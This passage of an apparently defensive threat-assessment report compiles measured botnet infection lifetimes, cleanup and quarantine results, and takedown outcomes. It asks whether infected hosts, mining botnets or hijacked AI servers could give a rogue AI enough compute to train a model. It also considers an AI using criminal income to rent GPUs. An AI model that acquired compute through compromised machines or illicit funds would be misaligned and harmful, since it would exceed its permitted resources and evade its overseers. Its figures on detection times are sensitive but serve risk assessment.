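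A controller can smooth out the daily cycle by using hosts in several time zones, but this doesn't make individual sessions any longer. Suppose there are 10,000 infected PCs in each of three regions that are eight hours apart. In each region, 40% are on during the eight working hours and 10% at other times. The controller then always has 4,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 6,000 live hosts. Every eight hours, 3,000 go offline in one region and 3,000 others come online in the next, so half the live hosts change three times a day.

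Routers, cameras and servers usually stay on day and night, while people often switch off their PCs. Herwig and colleagues report that the operators of Carna, a botnet of about 420,000 small devices in 2012, said roughly 85% of its hosts were available at any time. In Torpig, a botnet of PCs, only 27% of the hosts that contacted its server over ten days did so in a typical hour. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some of Torpig's hosts joined or left during those ten days, but the difference is large and in the expected direction.

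### The figures side by side

The table leaves out the lifetimes of command servers. A "run" is an unbroken infection, which ends at a restart.

| Botnet and devices | Sample and dates | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime: routers, cameras and similar | 10.5 million keys, January–May 2018 | Median run | About 5 hours | Herwig and colleagues |
| Hajime, without updates | 8–18 March 2018 | Median run; share over a day | 5.6 hours; 18.3% | Herwig and colleagues |
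| Hajime, without updates | 14–24 April 2018 | Median run; share over a day | 6.9 hours; 23.7% | Herwig and colleagues |
| Mirai and variants: routers | Part of a study of 203,920 hosts, early 2018 | Mean run | 12 hours (standard deviation 89) | Griffioen |
| Raptor Train: routers, cameras, storage | About 30,000 hosts, published 2024 | Mean time in contact with a command server | 17.44 days | Black Lotus Labs |
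| 5socks: old routers and home devices | About 1,000 hosts a week, tracked for over a year | Average lifetime | Over a week | Lumen |
| NSOCKS: routers and home devices | Over 35,000 hosts a day, published 2026 | Share active for a month or longer | About 40% | Lumen |
| NSOCKS, by address | 1.48 million addresses, 2025 | Mean active days per address, calculated above | 2.9 days | Lumen |
| SystemBC: mostly virtual servers | About 1,500 hosts a day over several months | Share infected for well over a month | Close to 40% | Black Lotus Labs |
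| SystemBC: mostly servers at hosting companies | 10,340 addresses, tracking began in 2025 | Mean infection | 38 days | Silent Push |
| DanaBot: mostly home PCs | Late 2024 to May 2025 | Share in contact on one day only; share under three days | 50%; 75% | Black Lotus Labs |
| Mylobot: PCs, by address | 1.38 million addresses, 2025 | Mean active days per address, calculated above | 3.2 days | Lumen |

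## Which infected hosts could do the computing, and how long do those last?

Most of the lifetimes above were measured on routers and cameras, which are far too small and slow to train a language model. Machines with GPUs could do the work, but no published measurement shows how long they stay infected. The closest evidence comes from botnets that mine cryptocurrency, attacks on AI servers, and records of how long intruders go unnoticed in company networks.

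### What a worker needs

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, fits in 4 gigabytes, so many home PCs can run it. To train it the usual way, a computer stores about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the correction calculated from the current batch, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that smooth the corrections. The total is 128 gigabytes, plus space for the intermediate results of each step.

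A typical home router has perhaps 256 megabytes of memory, enough for 16 million weights. A controller could split the model so that each router holds a small part and passes its results on, but one copy of the 8-billion-weight model would need 500 routers. Griffioen found that Mirai infections on routers lasted 12 hours on average. At that rate, one of the 500 would drop out about every minute and a half, and the others would have to wait for a replacement.

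Speed is an even bigger obstacle. The table compares some devices with the chips Reflection AI used to train Beam. The figures for the router and the small server are rough estimates, and the other two come from the manufacturer's specifications.

| Device | Memory | Largest model it could train alone | Peak operations per second | Number equal to one Beam chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | 256 MB | 16 million weights | 10^10 | 225,000 |
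| Small server with four processor cores | 16 GB | 1 billion weights | 10^11 | 22,500 |
| Gaming card (RTX 4090) | 24 GB | 1.5 billion weights | 1.65 × 10^14 | 14 |
| Data-centre GPU (A100) | 80 GB | 5 billion weights | 3.12 × 10^14 | 7 |

At its peak of 600,000 devices, Mirai had less raw speed than three of the 6,144 chips that Beam trained on. The gap between GPUs and ordinary processors was smaller in Folding@home, where each GPU contributed about 270 times as much as each processor, according to Kryś and colleagues' count.

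The best evidence for long infections comes from SystemBC hosts, which stayed infected for 38 days on average. But these were mostly servers at hosting companies, and cheap rented servers rarely have GPUs, so that average may not hold for hosts with GPUs.

### What mining botnets could compute

Cryptocurrency mining is the nearest precedent for stealing computing power on a large scale. Mining software makes huge numbers of guesses at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and correct answers earn coins. As in training, the controller wants the processors to work hard for weeks. But mining hosts don't have to exchange data with each other, and when one leaves, the others carry on. Mining botnets therefore show how much computing a controller can get, but not whether the hosts could train a model together.

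Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues carried out the first large-scale study of Bitcoin-mining botnets, *Botcoin* (2014). A UC San Diego news release says they found infected PCs in more than 60 countries, and that most major operators collected between a few hundred and a few thousand bitcoin from December 2011 to November 2013. ZeroAccess, one of the best-known botnets, mined on at least 2,600 computers in the United States. These figures don't show how long any one PC mined.

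Bitcoin miners later moved to specialised chips, and PCs could no longer compete. Many criminals switched to Monero, which suits ordinary processors better. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* describes one of the largest of these botnets, which the company had followed since May 2017. Using a sinkhole, Proofpoint and its partners counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, most of them probably servers. By early 2018 the operators had mined about 8,900 Monero, then worth $2.8 million to $3.6 million. They were earning about $8,500 a day, or 1.6 cents per host.

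Smominru was still spreading in August 2019. *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) reports that it infected 90,000 machines that month, but also gives a rate of 4,700 a day. That rate would make about 146,000 in the month, so the daily figure may include repeat infections. The botnet was over two years old by then, but neither report gives the length of time individual machines stayed in it.

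According to the attackers' own records, which Harpaz could see, most of the machines had one to four processor cores, and only a little over 200 had more than eight. If all 526,000 hosts in the earlier count were like the small server in the table, their combined peak speed would have equalled that of about 23 of Beam's chips. Training Beam at that speed would take nearly 16 years, even if the hosts worked together as efficiently as chips in one data centre.

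To train an AI model, the operators could have done better by renting GPUs with the money. At $3 to $4 an hour, a recent cloud price for an A100, $8,500 a day rents about 100 of them. The 526,000 hosts had a combined theoretical speed of about 170 A100s, but 100 A100s in a data centre would be much more useful for training because they have enough memory and fast connections. This supports the objection that an AI with criminal income would have little use for ordinary infected computers.

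### Attacks on AI servers

Since at least late 2023, criminals have also been taking over machines that run AI software, and some of these machines have the right hardware for training. Most reports count exposed servers, meaning those that strangers can reach over the internet. Many of these are not infected, and some are decoys that researchers set up.

The largest count is of servers running Ray, free software that divides computing jobs among a group of machines, called a cluster. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers and an active campaign to mine cryptocurrency on them. They confirm that attackers took over some of the servers but don't say how many. One compromised cluster contained A100 GPUs, and another had more than a thousand machines.

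The cluster of a thousand machines probably contained few GPUs. Lumelsky and Elbaz value it at $3 million to $4 million a year in cloud rental, which is less than 50 cents an hour for each machine, while an A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour to rent. At those prices, $4 million a year would rent at most about 150 A100s. That many would still match the raw speed of nearly the entire Smominru botnet, so a controller looking for training hardware would do better to find a few good clusters than to infect half a million ordinary machines.

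The only measure of how long access lasted is that one connection to a compromised Ray cluster had been open for 22 hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign may have been running since September 2024, but that doesn't show how long any infection lasted.

ComfyUI, a program for generating images, often runs on machines with powerful GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) found just over 1,000 exposed installations, excluding decoys. According to the attacker's logs, one pass over about 6,400 addresses found 624 running ComfyUI and took over 97. The operation had no mining income on 11 March 2026 but was making money by 28 March. The attacker's database had fields for each host's GPUs and last contact, but Censys published no totals from it.

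Many ComfyUI users rent their machines from cloud companies. A rented machine disappears from a botnet when the customer ends the rental, even if nobody has noticed the infection. A criminal group can also lose a machine to rivals. Censys found mining groups shutting down one another's software, as did Lumelsky and Elbaz. A machine with a good GPU might therefore stay compromised for months without any one group keeping it for long.

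The best data on how long AI servers stay reachable come from Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. In *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne reports that it and Censys scanned the internet over 293 days and found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts. They saw 36% of these only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and made up nearly 76% of all sightings. Mirai showed the same pattern, with a few long-lasting hosts making up much of the population. If SentinelOne told hosts apart by their addresses, some of those seen only once may have been home computers whose addresses had changed.

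Within the persistent group, SentinelOne found 5,000 capable hosts that were available 87% of the time on average. These were open to strangers but not necessarily infected, and the average doesn't show how long they ran without a break. Hosts on home networks seemed to run more intermittently than rented servers.

If each of the 5,000 had an RTX 4090, which is a generous assumption, about 4,350 would be live at any moment. Their combined peak speed would equal that of 319 of Beam's chips, and training Beam on them would take about 14 months. A much smaller run, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens, would take less than six days at Reflection AI's efficiency. Machines spread across the internet would be less efficient, but a few thousand good GPUs could still train a modest model, even if they couldn't match a leading company.

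Most of the hosts are probably weaker than that. The most common models on them have 8 to 14 billion weights, usually compressed to four bits per weight, and fit in 4 to 7 gigabytes of memory. A computer with 7 gigabytes could train a model of less than half a billion weights on its own. Ollama also works without a GPU, and attackers who took over a decoy Ollama server run by Akamai used its CPU to mine cryptocurrency.

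The data on more recent attacks has the same gap. By October 2026, a mining botnet had infected more than 3,400 servers, most of them running AI tools such as Ollama and LiteLLM (Markovic, 2026, *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*). LiteLLM forwards requests to models that often run elsewhere, so a server running it may have no GPU. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026), from the same month, reported hundreds of exposed servers that did have GPUs. The NVIDIA flaw let attackers crash the GPU monitoring software, but the count doesn't show that anyone had taken over the servers.

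Intruders can compromise a large share of servers that don't require a login. Compare the Cloud's *Compromised server infrastructure and cybersecurity* reports a study of OpenWebUI, a chat interface for language models, in which 45 of 98 such servers showed signs of compromise. SC Media's *OpenWebUI servers targeted for extensive cryptomining* dates the attacks to late 2024 onwards, but neither article gives an infection date for any particular server.

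Darktrace's *How attackers abuse the Chinese Nezha monitoring tool* has rare data on servers leaving a botnet. The attackers' control panel listed 141 infected servers, of which 45, about a third, were still online when Darktrace looked. Without the infection dates, we can't calculate how long servers stayed in the botnet, and the list wasn't limited to servers with GPUs.

| Software on the servers | Machines | Status | Evidence of GPUs | Evidence of duration | Source |
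|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Over 230,000 | Exposed; an unknown number compromised | A100s in one cluster | One connection open for 22 hours | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| ComfyUI | 97 in one pass | Compromised | Often powerful, but no count | None | Censys |
| Ollama | 175,108 over 293 days | Exposed | No count | 5,000 hosts available 87% of the time | SentinelOne |
| Mostly AI tools, including LiteLLM and Ollama | Over 3,400 | Infected | No count | None | Markovic |
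| OpenWebUI | 45 of 98 | Compromised | No count | None | Compare the Cloud |

At least one seller now advertises a botnet for AI work, in a criminal forum post that Morag (2026) describes in *Mycelium Framework*. The software would sort infected machines by their processors, GPUs and installed models, then give them suitable jobs. The seller provided no code or proof that it works, and Morag found no other trace of it but considers most of the individual features technically credible. The advertised jobs include running finished models and cracking passwords, but not training. Each machine can do either of those jobs independently, as it can with mining.

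### How long intruders go unnoticed in companies

Many of the best GPUs belong to companies and universities, so the time an intruder can spend in an organisation's network gives some idea of how long a controller could use them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

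The 14-day figure could underestimate how long an intrusion would go unnoticed if the controller wanted computing power. In 14% of cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim found out because the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand money. Someone training a model would have no reason to do that. Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, which makes it hard to tell when a longer intrusion began.

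But training would be much easier to notice than spying, because it needs the GPUs at close to full speed for weeks, while a spy can copy documents occasionally and leave the machines almost idle. At $3 an hour, an A100 costs about $26,000 a year, so its owner is likely to have other work for it and to notice when that work slows down. An infected GPU server would therefore probably last less than 122 days, and its owner could easily discover the infection in less than 14 days.

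The longest intrusions happened on machines that can't train a language model. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access, went undiscovered for 393 days on average. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders put it on network appliances, which have little storage and can't run ordinary security software.

All these figures measure how long an intruder was somewhere in a network, which may be longer than the intruder spent on any one machine. An intruder might enter through an office PC and reach the GPU servers only in the last few days. Intruders can also keep some access after they are discovered, since the company still has to find and clean every affected machine.

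## How fast does an infected population shrink through cleanup alone?

The best measurements come from the Conficker botnet, because defenders kept logging the infected machines for years after its operators lost control of them. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, or about 5% in six weeks. Individual infections can end much sooner. When a European internet provider cut off customers who had infected devices, 92% of them were clean within two weeks, as were 74% of a comparison group who weren't told about their infections.

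### A botnet without a controller

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. The worm also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove. Trend Micro, a security company, cites estimates of up to 9 million infected computers at its peak.

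In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group. Every day they registered or blocked the names the hosts would try to contact. In March, small mistakes twice let the controllers reach part of the botnet and install a new version, which generated 50,000 names a day instead of 250. In April, the controllers used it to sell fake antivirus software at $50 to $100 a copy, and nearly a million people bought it. Police arrested several people connected with the scheme in 2011, but by then most of the botnet was out of the controllers' reach. The Working Group considered the cleanup of infected machines its greatest failure.

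The size of an active botnet depends both on its controllers, who keep infecting machines and changing the software, and on defenders, who try to remove it. Conficker was useful to researchers because it had lost its controllers, leaving only the defenders at work. Microsoft had also released all its fixes by early 2009, so no later fix could cause a sudden drop in infections. As Asghari and colleagues point out, the number of infected machines after that mostly reflects what owners did with their machines. It doesn't reflect cleanup alone, though, because the worm could still spread without a controller.

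### A curve for each country

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's logs from 2009 to 2014 to compare 62 countries. They started with the 34 members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), seven other EU members, and 23 countries with many Conficker or spam-sending hosts. They then dropped India and Malaysia because of the measurement problems described earlier. To adjust for country size, they divided each country's hourly count of infected addresses by its number of broadband subscribers.

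Infections rose quickly in every country, levelled off, and then slowly fell. Most peaks came around the end of 2010, well after Microsoft's fixes and before the arrests, so neither explains the decline. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of unprotected machines to infect.

They described each country's history with a curve in two parts. Up to the peak, the number of infected machines at time t is

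K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

and after the peak it is

H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

The first formula describes logistic growth. The number of hosts multiplies quickly at first, at a rate set by r, then levels off as it approaches K, the most that the country's vulnerable machines allow. It passes half of K at time t₀. The population peaks at time t_P, and its peak height H is the value of the first formula at t_P, so the two parts of the curve meet. The second formula describes exponential decay, in which the population loses the same fraction of its remaining hosts every week, set by the decay rate γ.

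The curves fitted well, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1 in every country. Asghari and colleagues also tried epidemic models, but these fitted worse in almost every country. The basic epidemic model also assumes that nobody catches the disease twice, but computers can be reinfected with Conficker, and in some countries very different settings matched the data equally well. China's count dropped unusually sharply in late 2010, possibly because people there were switching to a newer kind of internet address that the sinkhole couldn't observe.

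The median decay rate was 0.009 per week. At that rate, e^(−0.009 × 52), or 63%, of infected hosts remain after a year, and the population halves every ln 2 / 0.009, or 77, weeks. In six weeks it shrinks by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 6), or about 5%.

| Country | Decay rate per week | Half-life | Loss in 6 weeks | Loss in 13 weeks | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the slowest | 0.005 | 139 weeks | 3% | 6% | 23% |
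| Median | 0.009 | 77 weeks | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| Halving every year | 0.0133 | 52 weeks | 8% | 16% | 50% |

A few countries cleaned up infections faster than the last row shows. Belarus was the fastest, but cleanup still took years there. A population shrinking that slowly would still have nearly all of its infected computers after a three-month training run.

But Conficker's hosts sat idle, so their owners had little reason to look for a problem. Many were also old, neglected PCs, so they stayed infected but would be of little use for training. A botnet that ran good machines at full load would probably lose them faster.

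### What national programmes achieved

Several countries set up programmes to help people clean infected computers. An internet industry association launched Germany's programme, Botfrei, in 2010 with some government money. Botfrei identified people with infected PCs, warned them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also had programmes, and Finland had run one since 2005.

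If the programmes worked, Conficker should have shrunk faster in those countries. Asghari and colleagues compared their decay rates with everyone else's and got a p-value of 0.54. Even if the programmes had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. With so few programmes to compare, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected a doubling of the decay rate.

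In 2010, between 64% and 89% of the infected machines in these seven countries were on the networks of retail internet providers, which the programmes covered. The lack of progress is therefore hard to explain by infections in places the programmes didn't cover, such as company networks. The Netherlands is an exception to this lack of progress. The retail providers' share of infected machines there fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so their customers' machines must have been disappearing from the botnet much faster than other Dutch machines.

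Another possible explanation is that the programmes ignored Conficker, although participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed the sinkhole's data on to providers. The providers may not have acted on it, since warning customers costs money and the botnet no longer had a controller. Botfrei's staff also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the programme started.

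Asghari and colleagues think providers who ignored Conficker made a mistake, because an infected machine is usually open to other malware. They compared the Conficker logs with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet that stole bank details. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 1.9 million addresses contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole and 12 million contacted Conficker's. About 284,000 addresses, or 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses, were in both lists.

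Some of these matches must be false, because addresses are reassigned and shared. When Asghari and colleagues matched the lists day by day, the overlap fell to 6%. That is still high, since each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers. Neglected PCs evidently get infected by more than one botnet, so a new botnet can pick up many of the machines that an old one has left behind.

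Countries differed much more in how many machines Conficker infected than in how fast they got rid of it. At the peak, the hourly count of infected machines ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to over 1%. Part of this difference came from how many people used Windows XP or Vista, the most common vulnerable versions. Unlicensed software seems to have mattered too, perhaps because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Allowing for other differences, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as countries with little. Countries with less developed computing and internet services had 2.2 times as many as more developed ones.

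The decay rates were harder to explain. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may have come from people buying new PCs or newer versions of Windows. But across countries, the rate at which Conficker declined was only weakly correlated (0.26) with the rate at which people stopped using XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker even declined more slowly than XP and Vista did, so the owners of infected PCs must have been slower to upgrade than the average user.

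### How much of Conficker is left

Just under a million machines were still infected in late 2014. About a year later, DomainTools reported over 700,000 infected addresses. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* reports that Conficker made up 20% of the attacks the security company Check Point recognised in March 2016. The last worldwide count, which eWeek took from the Conficker Working Group at about the same time, was some 600,000 addresses. The DomainTools and Working Group figures are counts of addresses rather than machines, so they can't be used to check the decay rate.

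After that, there are only counts of detections. *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender was recording up to 150,000 detections a month around 2020. One infected machine can cause many detections by repeatedly attacking protected ones, so the number of infected machines could have been much smaller.

Some networks got rid of Conficker almost completely. Jisc, which runs the network used by British universities, stopped its own monitoring for the worm because it was producing only a handful of alerts a day (Jisc, 2014).

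Cleanup has been much less successful in factories and power plants. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, Carhart and Hoff (2026) draw on their work for the security company Dragos to report that Conficker is still spreading in industrial networks. Some plants still run control computers on Windows XP because replacing them could cost millions. These plants may be able to stop for maintenance only once or twice a year, and some suppliers' contracts forbid any changes to the software. Even after a successful cleanup, a visiting technician's laptop or USB stick can bring the worm back.

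If the median decay rate had held since 2014, only about 3,000 infected machines would remain worldwide at the end of 2026. The real number could well be higher, because the decline should slow over time. Machines whose owners update or replace them drop out early, so a growing proportion of those left are hard to clean.

### Why a slow decline doesn't mean long infections

It is tempting to conclude from the 77-week half-life that a typical PC stayed infected for over a year. But a sinkhole's count falls only by the difference between the machines that leave and the machines that join. Suppose that owners clean a fraction c of the infected machines each week and that the worm adds b new infections for each existing one. The decay rate is then

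γ = c − b

and very different values of c and b can give the same γ. The table shows three invented cases, all with Conficker's median decay rate. It assumes that every infected machine has the same chance of being cleaned each week, which makes the average infection 1/c weeks long.

| Cleaned per week (c) | New infections per week (b) | Decay rate (γ) | Average infection | Original infections left after six weeks |
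|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 | 111 weeks | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 20 weeks | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 2 weeks | 5% |

In all three cases the population shrinks by 5% in six weeks, but in the last one, new infections have replaced nearly all the original ones by then. Someone running a training job on these machines would then have to add a new worker, or bring back an old one, for almost every machine in the botnet. The decay rate therefore gives only an upper limit of 111 weeks on how long the average infection lasts, and the true figure could be far lower.

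Nobody has measured b for Conficker, but it wasn't zero. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers had caught the worm again soon after removing it, while others ignored repeated warnings. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines were infected again after a restart. A PC that caught the worm again within a day could appear continuously infected in the sinkhole's logs.

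The decay rate also leaves out the quickest cleanups. It describes the decline from late 2010 onwards, when Conficker was two years old, so it excludes owners who removed the infection within days in 2009.

### Cutting customers off

To measure how long individual machines stay infected, researchers have to follow the same customers over time, which an internet provider can help them do. A provider can also press infected customers to clean up their machines by moving their connections into a quarantine known as a walled garden.

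*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) studied such a system at a European provider with several million customers. The provider received daily lists of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation. It then blocked each affected home customer from all but 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and sources of removal tools. Trying to visit any other site led to a page about the infection. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. After they had done this twice within 30 days, only the provider's staff could release them. Anyone who did nothing was released automatically after 30 days.

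Between April and October 2017, the provider quarantined 1,208 customers, some of them several times. Most had malware on their PCs, including 44 with Conficker, and 275 had Mirai on some other device. Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean only if no new report arrived for 30 days after the quarantine.

After one quarantine, 69% of the customers were clean and stayed clean for the rest of the study. Another 4% were clean for at least 30 days but caught the same malware again, and 27% were still infected. Some of that 27% cleaned up at a later attempt, and a month after the first warning only 7% of all the customers were still infected. Customers who released themselves from quarantine did almost as well as those who had to convince the staff, so most don't seem to have released themselves without cleaning up.

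A loss of 93% in a month is far faster than Conficker's decline. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many customers would have got rid of the malware anyway. The provider's next experiment suggests that many might have, at least for Mirai.

### A trial with a comparison group

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of Mirai cleanup that ran from November 2017 to April 2018. When a customer first appeared in Shadowserver's reports, the researchers randomly assigned them to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no warning for 14 days. They also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in the preceding months, and two groups who never received warnings: customers of the provider's cheaper brand and business customers.

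Besides Shadowserver's reports, the researchers used decoy devices and a network telescope of about 300,000 addresses to check whether each customer was still infected. An infected device can go undetected for days, so they kept watching for 21 days after the two-week trial. If an infection reappeared, they counted the customer as never having been clean. This rule changed the result for 34 customers and may have made cleanup look slower than it was, because some of those customers had probably been reinfected.

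| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, standard instructions (before the trial) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

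Quarantine helped, and the difference from the group that got no warning is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Email made no detectable difference. Only half of the emailed customers who later gave an interview remembered getting the message.

Surprisingly many infections ended without any warning to the customer. About 37% of those in the comparison group disappeared from the telescope's records within an hour, after only one or two sightings. Restarts, which remove Mirai, probably explain much of this. They may also explain why business customers stayed infected longer, because companies tend to leave their equipment on.

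Restarts don't explain why so few customers were infected again. In the lab, Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices, restarted them, and put them back on the internet with the same weak settings. Six were reinfected with Mirai, in an average of two to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, was still clean after 48 hours. Yet of the 97 customers from before the trial, only five were infected again in the following five months.

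Something more than a restart must have protected these customers. About 40% of the quarantined customers told the provider that they had disconnected a device, which would work. Others changed passwords or reset their routers. Around a third ran an antivirus program on their PC, which doesn't clean an infected camera, but many of them also unplugged a device. These steps don't account for the customers who received no warning, most of whom also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

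A later student thesis, *A Visit to the Crime Scene*, reports a Mirai cleanup rate of 60% to 76%, closer to the result without quarantine. But quarantine did help in a related case. *Tell me you fixed it* covers 1,688 customers whose equipment was not infected but ran services that attackers could misuse, and 87% of those quarantined fixed the problem.

The Mirai trial also shows that a population's decay rate can greatly understate how fast individual devices are cleaned up. Across the provider's home network, the number of infected addresses per day fell from about 150 to under 80 over the five months to the end of the trial, a decay rate of about 0.03 per week. In the group that got no warning, 26% were still infected after two weeks, a cleanup rate of 0.67 per week, more than 20 times as high. New infections must have replaced most of those that ended. Long infections also count for more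 in the daily totals, so the two rates describe somewhat different mixes of devices. Even so, someone with only the daily totals would have concluded that half the infections lasted more than five months, when the median in the group without a warning was less than three days.

Quarantine would disrupt a training run sooner than the cleanup figures suggest, because a host can't exchange data with other workers once the provider blocks its connection, even if its owner never removes the malware. But the provider can only block customers it knows are infected. On a typical day, Shadowserver's list contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the telescope detected, and the provider didn't quarantine business customers.

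Few providers use quarantine, partly because the system and staff cost money and partly because customers dislike it. In the 2018 study, about 10% of quarantined customers complained, including shop owners whose card terminals had stopped working, and 3% threatened to leave.

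## What happens after a takedown, and how often are hosts infected again?

A takedown can cut the controller off from a botnet within hours, but it often leaves the malware on the hosts, as it did with Conficker. Some botnets never recover, while others come back within months or years. Rival criminals can also take over the abandoned hosts within days. A cleaned host may soon catch the same malware again, because the weakness that let it in is often still there.

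### Taking control and removing the malware

Emotet, a botnet of PCs that first appeared in 2014, spread through spam email and installed other criminals' malware on the machines it infected. Police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says the servers held the addresses of about 1.6 million computers, apparently infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. The police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file stopped the criminals from communicating with those computers but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

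Emotet itself was also still on the computers. German police removed it three months later with a command set to run at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* gives the number of computers as about one million.

Takedowns don't always work. Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. In late 2023, somebody, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent its hosts an update that shut down the malware and replaced it. Yet Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so the botnet was not much smaller than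 before. Each Mozi host stores a copy of the malware and passes it on to other devices, so the botnet can keep spreading without servers or a controller.

Many takedowns only seize servers and domain names. On 19 March 2026, American authorities did this to four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against the people who ran them. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Nokia, which took part in the operation, says in *One year later* (2026) that most of the infected home devices are still compromised and that other attackers have installed their own ways in.

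An internet provider can get a similar result on its own network by blocking traffic to known command servers. A Latin American provider started doing this on 7 May 2026, and the attack traffic leaving its network immediately dropped by about a terabit per second. The devices stayed infected but received no more commands.

### Which botnets came back

Emotet was gone for about ten months. It returned on 14 November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on PCs that TrickBot had already infected. TrickBot had also been through a takedown, in late 2020, and had gained over 140,000 victims since then, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues.

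Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) reports that Emotet infected about 130,000 machines in the four months after its return. That is about 1,100 a day, compared with about 5,500 a day for the 1.6 million computers on the police list. The new Emotet was probably growing much more slowly than the old one, though the comparison is rough because the police figure comes from Emotet's own servers and the newer one from traffic that Lumen could observe.

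The controllers of KV-botnet immediately tried to get their hosts back. KV was a network of office routers and firewalls that Chinese state hackers used to hide where their traffic came from. A US court approved the first warrant against it on 6 December 2023, and the FBI then sent the hosts commands to remove the malware and protect the devices. According to Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet*, the controllers spent eight hours on 8 December trying to infect devices, nearly ten hours the next day, and another hour on 11 December. They targeted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all Netgear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet.

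This effort failed. Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the KV botnet's command servers and later to a backup set. Black Lotus Labs found no new command servers in January 2024 and concluded that the botnet was effectively inactive.

KV's sister network, JDY, survived the takedown. The controllers used it to scan the internet for vulnerable machines. The FBI doesn't seem to have targeted it, but its servers were inactive for 15 days, probably because the controllers were busy trying to save KV. JDY shrank from about 1,500 hosts to about 650 by mid-January 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500 again, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*.

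JDY has returned to the size it was before the takedown, which may have taken as long as 29 months. Black Lotus Labs describes it as having more than doubled since the takedown, and Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, repeats this, but that comparison starts from the botnet's lowest point. Many of the hosts must be different from the earlier ones, because JDY used to consist entirely of two models of Cisco router and now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers.

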